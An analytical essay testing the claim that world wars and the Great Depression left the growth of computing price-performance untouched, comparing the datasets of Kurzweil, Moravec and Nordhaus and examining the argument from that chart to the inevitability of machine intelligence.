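# Did Wars and Depressions Leave the Growth of Computing Untouched? The Evidence and the Argument from It to Inevitability

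## What is the claim that wars and depressions could not slow computing?

In the late 1990s the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil charted how much calculation a fixed sum of money had bought across the twentieth century. The chart starts with punched-card equipment of the kind that processed the 1890 US census and ends with personal computers, and its points climb fairly regularly. The period it covers includes two world wars and the Great Depression, which began in 1929. Kurzweil later said that none of these events had left a visible mark. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist who has extended and republished the chart for years, went further and described the pace of innovation as independent of the economy. Some people have concluded that if catastrophes on that scale could not slow computing, no law or treaty will.

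### What the chart measures

The chart plots price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum, usually $1,000 in inflation-adjusted dollars, can buy. A $20,000 machine that performs 100 calculations a second has a price-performance of 5. A successor that costs twice as much and runs four times as fast has a price-performance of 10. Price-performance doesn't measure machine sales, the world's total computing, or manufacturers' profits, all of which can collapse in a slump while price-performance stays the same or rises.

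Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If price-performance doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty. On ordinary graph paper, a century of such growth looks almost flat until it rises steeply at the end. On a logarithmic chart, each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. In a talk that Partisan Review (2000) printed, Kurzweil explained that each line up his chart stands for a factor of one hundred. A machine twice as good as its neighbour is therefore higher by only about a seventh of the gap between lines, so the trend can look smooth even when neighbouring machines differ by a factor of two.

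Kurzweil's points did not in fact fall on a straight line. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, reported that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Growth whose rate itself rises exponentially is double exponential growth, and it curves upward even on a logarithmic chart. The essay gives a formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

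calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent for 1900 is 6 − 11 = −5, or one calculation every 100,000 seconds, a little less than one a day. For 1950 it is about 0.06, or just over one calculation per second. For 2000 it is 9.4, or about 2.5 billion per second. The formula gives an increase of five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the first half of the century and more than nine in the second. The implied doubling time falls from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000.

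The claim concerns the price-performance of computing, which is different from Moore's law, although people often use the two names interchangeably. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. His observation is about chips, so it cannot cover the years before they existed. Jurvetson applies the name to the whole century, arguing that customers want computation, not transistors. When he writes that wars did not disturb "Moore's Law", he means price-performance.

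To carry the curve back before the chip, Kurzweil strings together five technologies:

- **Electromechanical calculators**, in which electric current drives or reads mechanical parts, as in the census machines of 1890.
- **Relays**, switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Kurzweil's example is a code-breaking machine that Alan Turing and his colleagues built in wartime Britain.
- **Vacuum tubes**, which switch current inside an airless glass bulb with no moving parts. A vacuum-tube computer gave the television network CBS its forecast of Eisenhower's victory in 1952.
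- **Transistors**, which do the same job in a small piece of solid material.
- **Integrated circuits**, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law begins only here.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil describes each of the five technologies as following an S-shaped curve of slow growth, rapid growth and levelling off. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. By that time transistors already had a market in portable radios, and they replaced the tubes. Kurzweil explains the whole succession by the law of accelerating returns, his thesis that information technologies improve exponentially, or faster, because each generation helps to build the next. For example, engineers drew the first computers on paper and now design new ones on computers. Since none of the five technologies led for the whole century, the claim that growth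 continued through the wars is about the sequence as a whole.

### How the claim took shape

The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, made charts of the same kind and read them as showing that growth sped up around the Second World War. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) plotted 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 and found a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940, then a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980. A thousandfold gain is ten doublings and a millionfold gain is twenty, so the doubling time fell from four years before 1940 to two years afterwards. Moravec dates this upward trend break, an increase in the growth rate itself, to the war, writing that the pace "quickened with the appearance of electronic computers during the war".

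Kurzweil set out the law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which brought the chart to a wide public. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the opening of his talk in *Partisan Review*, he described putting 49 well-known calculators and computers on a graph to find out what Moore's law was an example of. He traced one of the points to war. The British needed to try every setting of a German cipher machine, and because no suitable computer existed, Turing's team invented one.

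Kurzweil's 2001 essay, the text most often cited for his law, does not contain the familiar line about wars. He never mentions the Great Depression there and nowhere says that the world wars left computing untouched. His closest remark is that every point on his graphs stands for a human drama of innovation and competition, and that these chaotic processes nonetheless yield "smooth and predictable exponential trends". He does discuss recessions, which he expected to become shallow and short, but as events in the economy at large.

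The Acceleration Studies Foundation, a group that organised conferences on technological change, wrote in *What is Accelerating Change?* (2004) that several areas of computing had accelerated over the twentieth century "even independent of economic recession". Kurzweil took up the Depression a year later, in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, but there he discusses the economy rather than computing. In the body of the book he also writes, more generally, that crises such as asteroid strikes increase disorder for a time but end up deepening the order that biological evolution creates.

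By 2007 the argument mentioned wars directly, though in connection with a different graph. Kurzweil (2007) showed an audience the falling price of a transistor and remarked on how smooth the curve was, even though it reflected the work of thousands of companies in dozens of countries "with wars and recessions". His price series starts in 1968, so those wars cannot be the world wars. He explained the smoothness by comparing technology to a gas, in which each molecule moves unpredictably while the gas as a whole obeys precise laws. The analogy fits many small, separate accidents better than it fits a world war or a depression, which strikes every firm at once.

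The version of the claim now in circulation appeared in 2009, during the recession that followed the financial crisis. In a June blog post, *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), Jurvetson wrote that "the pace of innovation is exogenous to the economy", meaning that forces outside the economy determine it, and that the Depression, the world wars and various recessions had not meaningfully changed the long-term trajectory. Kurzweil made his plainest statement of the claim three weeks later, in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). Asked to explain his vision of the future as he would to a twelve-year-old, he said that price-performance had grown a trillionfold in a century and "You don't see any evidence of impact" from the Depression, either world war or the Cold War.

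Jurvetson repeated the point to students at Stanford that October, in a talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology*. He told them the chart was a reason for optimism because it showed "absolutely no coupling to the economy", whereas people in the middle of a recession might suppose that innovation dries up. He reused his sentence about the Depression and the wars in *Moore Evermore in Computer History* (2015). A later update of his chart spans 128 years and ends with chips built for neural networks.

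Kurzweil's main graph in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) now begins in 1939, with the first programmable computers. In a note beneath it, Kurzweil adds that approximations for earlier electromechanical devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s. The main graph therefore leaves out the First World War and the Depression, two of the three great shocks in the original claim, and the Second World War falls in the graph's first few years.

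Kurzweil has also changed his description of the line's shape. In 2001 he put the doubling time at a year and expected it to keep shrinking, which made the growth a double exponential. Discussing his new book on the radio, in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called it "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". He gave 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar for 1939 and 135 billion for the latest machine. That is about 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every nineteen months on average. The book puts the current doubling time at about sixteen months, and the double exponential has dropped out of his account. He had been inconsistent about this before, since *Turing’s Prophecy* also describes the machines since 1890 as forming an essentially straight line.

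### Three claims that people run together

The sentences quoted above do not all assert the same thing, and evidence for one can be worthless for another.

The narrowest claim is that computing's price-performance went undisturbed, and it has a stronger and a weaker form. Kurzweil denies that there is any evidence of impact, which rules out a temporary dip as well as a lasting change. Jurvetson speaks only of the long-term trajectory, so a few bad years followed by a recovery would not refute him. He also concedes that the revenues, profits and fates of individual companies may swing wildly. Both versions are hard to reconcile with Moravec's chart, on which the growth rate doubled at the time of the war, because a shock that speeds up a trend also disturbs it.

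A second claim concerns the whole economy. In the appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil writes that recessions, including the Great Depression, amount to a fairly weak cycle on top of underlying exponential growth. National output falls, but each time the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without the slump. This doesn't establish whether computing slowed, because the makers of calculating machines could have lost ten years of progress even if the economy fully recovered, or kept improving their machines even if it never did. The appendix also fits poorly with Jurvetson's word "exogenous", because in Kurzweil's equations society's spending on computing feeds back into computing's growth.

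The boldest of the three claims is that no policy could change the curve. Kurzweil comes close to saying this in the 2001 essay, where he writes that to stop the advance of intelligent machines we would have to "repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition". He also says it is inevitable that computers exceeding the human brain will emerge. He argues that companies will keep making slightly more intelligent products because they sell better, and he does not cite the wars as evidence. This commercial argument is separate from the argument from the chart, and either could fail without weakening the other.

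Other people's summaries use stronger wording. A magazine profile, *Kurzweil's law* (2001), said that Kurzweil's next book would present technological change as "unstoppable". Stanford's description of Jurvetson's talk uses the same word, although Jurvetson himself said only that innovation continues unabated. A critical account, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), describes Kurzweil's exponential trend as a supposed proof that the Singularity is "not just likely but inevitable". The Singularity is Kurzweil's name for a period he expects around 2045, when people merge with machine intelligence and change becomes too fast for unaided minds to follow.

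### The inevitability argument, step by step

Written out in full, the inference from the chart to politics has five steps:

1. The price-performance of computing held its course through two world wars and the Great Depression.
2. Those shocks were larger than any policy that governments are likely to adopt.
3. So no policy can bend the curve.
4. Cheap computing brings machine intelligence.
5. So restraint, meaning any deliberate attempt to slow, limit or stop the technology, is futile.

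Step 1 has clear owners in Kurzweil and Jurvetson. Moravec supplies a similar chart and does not share their reading of it.

Step 3 depends heavily on step 2, but neither man argues for step 2, so readers who want to reach step 3 have to assume step 2 themselves. In 2009 Kurzweil was explaining exponential growth to an imaginary child and Jurvetson was encouraging entrepreneurs, and neither purpose called for comparing a war with an export control or a licensing law. Jurvetson used the chart to advise businesses to plan on another twenty years of the same growth.

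The pseudonymous essayist Gwern rejects step 3 outright, arguing in *Slowing Moore's Law* that where the political will exists "even the most dramatic and accessible technology can decline". His examples are Ming China, which gave up the great sea voyages of the admiral Zheng He, and Tokugawa Japan, which suppressed firearms. He adds that anyone who draws a line through a few chosen points of history is cherry-picking. Many rival countries are improving computing at once, which was not true of the technology in either example, so the cases are better evidence that a state can abandon a technology than that a policy could slow computing. They do count against the idea that technologies in general only move forward.

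Step 4 moves from hardware to minds, and both chart-makers assert some form of it. In a 1998 paper, Moravec argued that the performance of AI programs tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, and predicted that cheap machines would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s. Kurzweil told Science Friday that he based most of his predictions on the price-performance chart, including the forecast that machines would reach human level by 2029. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs how he gets from there to 2045. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second. The world was already spending more than 10^11 dollars a year on computing, which is 10^8 lots of $1,000. Even if that budget didn't grow, a year's purchases would provide 10^25 calculations per second, a billion times Kurzweil's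 estimate for one human brain. AI Impacts describes the date as largely an extrapolation from hardware, combined with a guess about how much computation it takes to transform society.

Kurzweil himself qualified the step in 2001, when he called brain-scale hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and gave several pages to where the software might come from. Moravec describes a different complication in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), an online extract from his book. For several decades, he writes, the computers inside advanced AI and robotics systems stayed at about one million instructions per second, although computing was rapidly getting cheaper. In the mid-1960s American defence money had given researchers access to $10 million machines, but funding declined in the 1970s and they had to make do with $1 million ones. When price-performance rises tenfold and the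 budget falls tenfold, a laboratory has the same computing power as before. So the curve can hold while the computing power available to AI research stays flat, which in Moravec's account happened because governments changed what they funded.

Few people who accept the first step of the argument also accept the last. Kurzweil thinks broad bans are unworkable, but he endorsed narrow ones in 2001 and told Science Friday in 2024 that AI needed "some more guidelines". The Acceleration Studies Foundation declared computing's progress independent of recessions, then asked how people could best promote its balanced development.

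## Which machines make up the chart?

Each point on the chart represents one machine. The chart-maker has to choose which machines to include, then find each one's speed and its price in constant dollars. This is fairly easy for a modern personal computer, but each step depends partly on judgement for a desk calculator from 1911 or a one-off machine from a wartime laboratory.

ENIAC, an American vacuum-tube computer of 1946, illustrates how price-performance is calculated. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) lists its price as $600,000, or $4.33 million in 1997 dollars, and rates its speed at 0.00289 MIPS (million instructions per second), or 2,890 instructions per second. Dividing 2,890 by 4,330, the price in thousands of 1997 dollars, gives a price-performance of 0.67 instructions per second per thousand dollars.

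The speeds are the least certain part of the chart. In a comment published with Moravec's paper, Anders Sandberg objected that MIPS ratings depend heavily on the test program and the machine's design, and he expected most estimates to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Moravec answered that for recent machines the standard test suites usually agree to within a factor of two. Nobody ran such suites on a mechanical calculator, so someone had to decide how many computer instructions to count for each turn of the crank.

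There are also problems with the prices. Moravec lists a round $10,000 for each of the German engineer Konrad Zuse's first two machines, which looks like an estimate. The conversion to constant dollars also matters in the 1930s, because prices in general were falling. By Moravec's figures, $10,000 in 1929 equals about $91,000 in 1997 dollars, while $10,000 in 1938 equals $111,000. A calculator that sold for $10,000 in both years and ran at the same speed would therefore have lost 18% of its price-performance.

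The choice of machines can matter more than all of this. Moravec's table includes two computers from 1960, the IBM 1620 with a price-performance of about 1 and the DEC PDP-1 with 175, so a chart with only one of them would look very different for that year depending on which it used. A claim about the best computing that money could buy should rest on the frontier machine, the one with the best price-performance anywhere at that date. Moravec plots good and bad machines together, and Kurzweil describes his selection only as notable machines.

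### Two lists with the same early machines

The caption to Moravec's chart gives the number of computers as 150, but his data table has 134 rows. They run from an 1891 desk calculator to a 1997 personal computer and are heavily concentrated towards the end. Forty-five rows date from 1987 to 1994, and Moravec credits a computer architecture class at New York University with the data for those years. Only eleven rows date from before 1939, and one of those is a person calculating by hand.

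In his 1999 book, Kurzweil listed the 49 machines behind his chart: five mechanical, three relay-based, eleven with vacuum tubes, twelve with separate transistors and eighteen with integrated circuits. Forty of them date from 1946 or later.

The two lists overlap most on the early machines, for which there is the least evidence. Kurzweil's first eleven machines, up to an IBM computer of 1948, all appear in Moravec's table, though the dates sometimes differ. Kurzweil's published sources for two of his 2005 charts, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* and *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, include Moravec's data file and his 1988 book *Mind Children*. So where the two charts agree about the years before 1946, they don't independently confirm each other. The economist William Nordhaus published a further dataset in 2007 in *Two centuries of productivity growth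 in computing*.

### How many points fall in the wars and the Depression

Counting the machines by date gives this:

| Period | Kurzweil's list (49) | Moravec's table (134) |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–1918 | 0 | 0 |
| 1930–1938 | 0 | 1 |
| 1939–1945 | 4 | 8 |

Neither man plots a machine from the First World War. The nearest points are the Monroe Calculator of 1911 and an IBM tabulator of 1919.

Kurzweil's list contains no machines from the Depression. It goes from the National-Ellis 3000, a mechanical calculator of 1928, to the Zuse-2 of 1939. Moravec adds the Burroughs Class 16 of 1929 and the Zuse-1 of 1938. The Zuse-1 is the only machine in either list from 1930 to 1938, and it scores about 30% below the Burroughs. Because it was an experimental machine with a rounded price, its lower score is poor evidence that calculators got worse in the 1930s, but it is also no evidence that they improved.

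The Second World War has more points, but the wartime part of the curve depends heavily on Colossus, a secret, special-purpose vacuum-tube machine that British codebreakers used from 1943. Colossus was never for sale, and its price of $100,000 is an assumption. Moravec gives it a price-performance of 0.27, about seventy times that of the Zuse-2 four years earlier. Without Colossus, the best wartime figure is 0.0050, for the Zuse-4 of 1945, which is only a third better than the Zuse-2. ENIAC's 0.67 in 1946 shows that the large gain from electronics was real, but that point falls after the war.

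Kurzweil's four wartime machines are the Zuse-2, the Zuse-3, Colossus and the first relay calculator from Bell Telephone Laboratories. He leaves out two later Bell machines and the Harvard Mark 1 of 1944, all of which score below the Zuse-3 of 1941. Omitting them is reasonable for a chart of the frontier, and it also makes the line smoother.

Both lists also omit the machines that did most of the period's office work. According to Columbia University's history of computing, IBM had 10,000 tabulators on rental at the end of 1943, of which 64% were Type 405s and 30% were Type 285s. Neither model appears in either list. Customers rented these tabulators, so plotting them would require converting a monthly rent into a purchase price.

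Moravec's table also fits badly with his own summary of the early decades. In his caption, he describes a thousandfold gain over manual methods between 1900 and 1940. In the table, price-performance rises from 0.000084 for a person calculating by hand in 1892 to 0.0038 for the Zuse-2 in 1939, a 45-fold gain. That is five and a half doublings in 47 years, much slower than the doubling every four years that the caption implies. In raw speed, the fastest machine of 1939 is about 170 times as fast as the human. Colossus is the first machine to pass a thousandfold gain on either measure.

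In the same table, a person with pencil and paper does more calculation per dollar than any machine before 1919. Businesses bought calculators anyway. They may have been paying for accuracy, or Moravec's early figures may be off by a large factor.

### The engine that nobody built

The earliest machine on Kurzweil's list is the Analytical Engine, which he dates to 1900. The English inventor Charles Babbage designed it in 1833 as a general-purpose computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. The encyclopedia article *Tabulating Machines* notes that it was never fully built or operational. Mark Brader's *A Chronology of Digital Computing Machines (to 1952)*, which Kurzweil lists among his sources, reports that a committee looked into finishing it in 1879, after Babbage's death, and decided that this was impossible.

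Its place on the chart is therefore invented. Moravec dates the engine to 1910, prices it at $1 million in that year's money, and assumes it executes one instruction every 2.7 seconds. With those figures it scores 0.000031, close to the real machines of 1908 and 1911. If we moved it back to 1833 at the same real price, it would still score higher than the Hollerith tabulator of 1908, so the chart would begin with 75 years of no progress.

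The Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi raised the problem in 2002 and 2003, as part of a wider attack on the evidence for Moore's law and for Kurzweil's extension of it. He also objected that Kurzweil gave a higher price for the IBM 7090, a large transistor computer of 1959, than the historian Paul Ceruzzi does. Kurzweil replied that the trend stays intact if both points are removed from the chart.

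He is clearly right about the IBM 7090. Moravec's table lists it at $3 million, with a price-performance of 23. If the true price were half that, the price-performance would double to 46. Both values fall well within the 160-fold range between the two 1960 computers mentioned earlier. The error would also work against Kurzweil, because overstating the price understates the machine's price-performance.

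The Analytical Engine is one of the few points at the early end of the chart, but removing it changes the average doubling time over the whole century only a little. Price-performance doubles every 2.3 years on average from the engine in 1900 to the last personal computer in Moravec's table, and every 2.1 years starting from the 1908 Hollerith tabulator instead.

The estimated doubling time is much less stable for the decades before the Second World War. Kurzweil has five machines from before 1939. Without the engine there are four, the earliest from 1908. The table below shows the doubling time from a straight line fitted to those machines on a logarithmic chart, using Moravec's speeds and prices. The last row substitutes the Steiger Millionaire, a real mechanical calculator that Moravec dates to 1900.

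| Treatment of the Analytical Engine | Doubling time before 1939 |
|---|---|
| Kept at 1900, Kurzweil's date | 5.7 years |
| Moved to 1910, Moravec's date | 4.2 years |
| Removed | 4.4 years |
| Replaced by the Steiger Millionaire | 7.1 years |

Early growth looks faster without the engine, so Kurzweil didn't need it to produce a rising line. But including this one contestable point lengthens the pre-war doubling time from about four years to about seven. Price-performance would grow nearly sixfold in a decade if it doubled every four years, and less than threefold if it doubled every seven. To know whether the Depression slowed computing, we have to compare the 1930s with a normal rate, and we can't determine that rate from these data.

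Tuomi complained more broadly that people stretch Moore's law "far beyond available empirical evidence". In *The Pessimist*, the economist Arnold Kling summarises Tuomi's finding that, whichever version of the law one tests, the data tend to show a doubling time nearer three years than eighteen months. Over thirty years, doubling every eighteen months gives twenty doublings, a millionfold gain, while doubling every three years gives ten, a thousandfold gain. Tuomi separately disputed the claim that computing improves independently of demand.

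### What the fitted curve adds

Kurzweil has drawn more than one curve through his points. In 1999 he used a fourth-order polynomial, a curve with five adjustable coefficients, and reported that it was nearly straight, with a slight upward bend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he uses the double exponential formula from his 2001 essay to forecast when $1,000 will buy the computing power of a brain.

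The formula gives a value for every year of the century, including years from which Kurzweil has no machine. For 1929 the exponent is −2.44, which gives 0.0036 calculations per second per $1,000. For 1939 it is −1.33, which gives 0.047. On the curve, price-performance therefore rises thirteenfold between the Wall Street crash and the outbreak of war in Europe, doubling every 2.7 years.

Setting the curve beside Moravec's figures for the early machines on Kurzweil's list shows how closely it follows them:

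| Machine | Moravec's figure | Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical Engine (1900, unbuilt) | 0.000031 | 0.000010 |
| Hollerith Tabulator (1908) | 0.000027 | 0.000041 |
| Monroe Calculator (1911) | 0.000046 | 0.000073 |
| IBM Tabulator (1919) | 0.00033 | 0.00037 |
| National-Ellis 3000 (1928) | 0.00055 | 0.0028 |
| Zuse-2 (1939) | 0.0038 | 0.047 |
| Zuse-3 (1941) | 0.0041 | 0.081 |
| Colossus (1943) | 0.27 | 0.14 |

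Up to 1919 the curve stays within about a factor of three of the machines. It then rises away from them, and by 1941 it is twenty times too high. Two years later Colossus puts the machines back above it. Kurzweil's speeds and prices may differ somewhat from Moravec's, but the differences would have to be very uneven across the years to produce a gap that opens after 1919 and closes in 1943. A smooth curve through points like these will not show a slow stretch followed by a jump.

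No machine on Kurzweil's list dates from between 1929 and 1939, so no observation inside the decade supports the thirteenfold rise. The nearest points are the National-Ellis of 1928 and the Zuse-2 of 1939, and the curve's slope between them depends heavily on the forty machines from 1946 onwards, which dominate any curve fitted to the whole list. In Moravec's table, which includes machines from both 1929 and 1939, price-performance rose sevenfold from the Burroughs to the Zuse-2. That is about half the rise the curve implies, and it rests on just two machines. The Zuse-1, Moravec's only point from the slump, has about one-ninetieth of the price-performance that the curve gives for 1938.

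## Was progress steady through the Depression and the Second World War?

The most careful study of the period suggests that progress was not steady. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, found that the real cost of a calculation barely fell before 1945 and then halved about every year and a half. By his figures, the Depression came late in a long stretch of almost no progress, and the Second World War came at its end.

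In *The Progress of Computing*, a working version of the study, Nordhaus (2002) explained that Moravec's data came with little documentation and that some of it was wrong. He and Eric Weese therefore went back to original sources. They priced Zuse's first machine at about $52,700, for example, more than five times Moravec's figure. The final 2007 study covers 253 devices, including 32 technologies from before 1940, but Nordhaus considers the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates of the speed of early machines can differ by a factor of three.

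### How to compare an adding machine with a personal computer

Nordhaus counts a person calculating by hand as one unit of computing power. You have roughly one unit if you can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in eighty. Until the Second World War nearly all commercial machines did nothing but add, so he compares the early ones by how fast they add. If a machine couldn't multiply, he assumes that its operator multiplied by repeated addition. He then needs a formula that applies to both adding machines and computers, and he takes one from Moravec:

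computing power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

The numerator represents the amount of information in each operation, and the denominator is the average time per operation in a mix of seven additions to one multiplication. For the person just described, the average is (7 × 7 + 80)/8, or about 16 seconds. A machine that adds in one second and multiplies in ten averages 2.1 seconds, so with the same memory and word length it has 7.6 times the computing power.

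For machines from 1944 to 1972 he uses a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which also counts the time a computer spends reading data and outputting results. For later machines he uses instruction counts and then standard test programs, and he links all these measures with conversion scales. Large errors could build up in such a chain over a century, so he checked it. A colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a modern personal computer. Moravec's formula, applied directly to the results, rated the computer 470 billion times as powerful as a person, and the chain gave 410 billion, which is very close for a comparison on this scale.

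Nordhaus also measures cost differently from Kurzweil and Moravec, who divide a machine's speed by its purchase price. He charges 10% a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, spreads this over 2,000 hours of use, and adds operating costs. A $10,000 machine thus costs $2,000 a year, or $1 an hour, before operating costs. The difference matters most for the early machines. In the appendix to the 2002 version, the purchase price accounts for less than a fifth of the cost of calculating on a 1905 Burroughs adding machine, compared with 96% for ENIAC. Most of the rest of the Burroughs cost is presumably the operator's wages. Halving the price of that machine would have made a calculation less than 10% cheaper.

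### Almost no progress before the war

The table shows the median machine of each period in Nordhaus's data.

| Period | Computing power (person = 1) | Real cost per million units (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 92 |
| 1940s | 1,670 | 26 |
| 1950s | 118,000 | 0.76 |
| 1960s | 2.9 million | 0.034 |
| 1970s | 75 million | 0.00059 |

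The cost for the 1950s is corrected from the published figure of 76.4, which would mean that computing became three times as expensive after the 1940s. Nordhaus's companion table of growth rates instead shows the cost falling 39% a year from the 1940s to the 1950s and 43% a year from the 1950s to the 1960s. Only a figure of about 0.76 fits both rates, so the printed exponent is almost certainly wrong.

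He also fitted a line to the logarithm of cost, allowing the slope to change every ten years from 1945. Before 1945, the estimated fall in cost was 0.6% a year, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2.6% a year to a rise of about 1.4%, including no change. The cost of a calculation would take 115 years to halve at 0.6% a year, and 27 years at 2.6%.

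From 1945 to 1955 the cost fell at a logarithmic rate of 45% a year. Each year's cost was therefore about 64% of the previous year's, and the cost halved every 1.5 years.

Nordhaus tested which year best divides the data into two periods with different trends. The best fit was 1944, although the neighbouring years fit almost as well. The 2002 version, which used 187 devices, put the break at 1940 and estimated that costs were rising by 1.5% a year before it, which was again indistinguishable from no change. The date of the break is therefore uncertain by a few years, but both versions show a flat trend before it and a steep one after.

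This regression can't show whether the Depression slowed computing, because it fits a single slope to everything before 1945. The 2002 appendix lists the machines individually. With running costs included, a punched-card adding tabulator of 1907 had the cheapest calculations before the war, and no machine on the list beat it until the Atanasoff–Berry Computer, a vacuum-tube machine of 1942. By purchase price alone, which Kurzweil's chart uses, the best machine from 1919 until Colossus in 1943 was the Victor Model 110, a $100 adding machine, though the price of Colossus is a guess.

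By either measure, the frontier didn't move during the Depression, but it had already stopped at least ten years before the crash. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one wrong entry can create a false record and this list, too, omits IBM's widely rented tabulators.

A contest in Tokyo in 1946 gives some idea of how little machines had improved at simple addition. The US Army's most expert operator of the electric calculator in Japan competed against an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry. In the addition rounds, they added fifty numbers of three to six digits each. The champion averaged 75 seconds and the operator 120. The abacus won four of the five events. The champion was an exceptional user, however, and Nordhaus estimates that someone with the lowest grade of abacus licence was only about 10% faster than a person with pencil and paper.

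An advocate of steady progress could fairly object that speed of addition misses much of what improved between the wars, such as multiplication. The appendix contains a rough test of this. The Marchant Model M, a desk calculator of 1935, multiplied twice as fast as the Steiger Millionaire of 1895 and cost about a third less in constant dollars. Multiplication speed per dollar therefore tripled in forty years, which is one doubling every 25 years. Some of this progress may have come during the Depression, but it was far slower than any rate that Kurzweil gives.

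The number of machines grew much faster than their quality improved. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers produced about 120,000 calculating devices between 1901 and 1910 and 780,000 between 1911 and 1920, a decade that included the First World War. Businesses were buying far more calculation, though it had not become much cheaper.

### Why other estimates of pre-war growth are so much higher

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared several datasets and found that they agree fairly well from the 1940s onwards. In three of them, instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5 to 5.6 years, or doubled every 1.5 to 1.7 years. AI Impacts describes growth before the 1940s as "ambiguous and small". It was negative in an early version of Nordhaus's study, and tenfold every twenty years in a series that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended, which draws largely on Moravec's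 data.

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1910–1950 | Speed per dollar of purchase price | 3 years |
| Moravec | 1900–1940 | Speed compared with hand calculation | 4 years |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, in AI Impacts | About 48 years up to the 1940s | Speed per dollar of purchase price | 6 years |
| Nordhaus, median machines | Late 19th century to 1900–1939 | Cost including operation | 63 years |
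| Nordhaus, regression | Up to 1945 | Cost including operation | 115 years |

Moravec's thousandfold gain before 1940 is not directly comparable with his later millionfold gain. The earlier figure is for speed relative to hand calculation, while the later one, according to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, is for the computation available at a given cost.

In Nordhaus's data, the typical machine of 1900–1939 was 18 times as fast as a person, but its calculations still cost a fifth as much as a person's, because someone had to buy the machine and operate it. Late nineteenth-century machines were already 6.5 times as fast as a person, so the gain in speed over them was less than threefold.

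Kurzweil's period also hides the break. He averages over 1910 to 1950, which combines three decades of calculators and relay machines with the arrival of electronics. In Moravec's figures, price-performance doubled about 6.5 times in the thirty years from the Monroe Calculator of 1911 to the Zuse-3 of 1941, and then more than seven times in the five years to ENIAC. The average over the whole 35 years is one doubling every two and a half years, but this is a poor guide to the 1930s because more than half of the doublings came in the last five years.

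The choice of machines probably matters even more. The 2002 appendix lists two machines from 1919, the Victor adding machine at $100 and an IBM tabulator at $20,000. Going by purchase price, computing power cost about 820 times as much on the tabulator. From the tabulator to Colossus in 1943, price-performance rose 970-fold, doubling every 2.4 years, but from the Victor to Colossus it rose by less than a fifth.

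Kurzweil's list includes the tabulator and omits the Victor. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tabulator, which could do work that an adding machine couldn't. The appendix also gives it only a fortieth of the computing power of a 1902 tabulator, which suggests that its rating is too low. Jurvetson writes in *moores law over 125 years* (2023) that each dot on his version of the chart is the frontier of its day. By Nordhaus's figures, that isn't true of Kurzweil's machines from between the wars. The line rises more steeply than the frontier did when the early points are far below the frontier and the later ones are close to it.

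Errors in the early data alone are unlikely to account for the gap. A doubling every three years gives a ten-thousandfold gain over forty years. If the first machine's rating were three times too high and the last one's three times too low, correcting both would increase the measured gain only ninefold.

### A sharp break or a smooth curve?

Nordhaus's break could still be an artefact of fitting straight lines to a curve. If growth had been speeding up smoothly, dividing the data into segments would produce a break anyway. Jurvetson made a similar objection in 2009, warning that the choice of segments is "too tempting a source of bias".

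Nagy, Farmer and colleagues quoted this warning in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They studied six measures of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They tried to avoid the problem by keeping only the record-setting technologies for each measure. They also accounted for the tendency of neighbouring points to lie on the same side of a trend, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

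Their first finding was that steady exponential growth does not fit any of the six series. A curve with shrinking doubling times fits better:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are estimated constants. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, as it was in all six series, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. For example, if it were six years in 1900 and shrank by 0.05 years annually, it would be 3.5 years in 1950 and one year in 2000. It would reach zero in 2020, when performance would become infinite. Since that is physically impossible, growth of this kind has to end, although the estimated dates are too uncertain to be useful.

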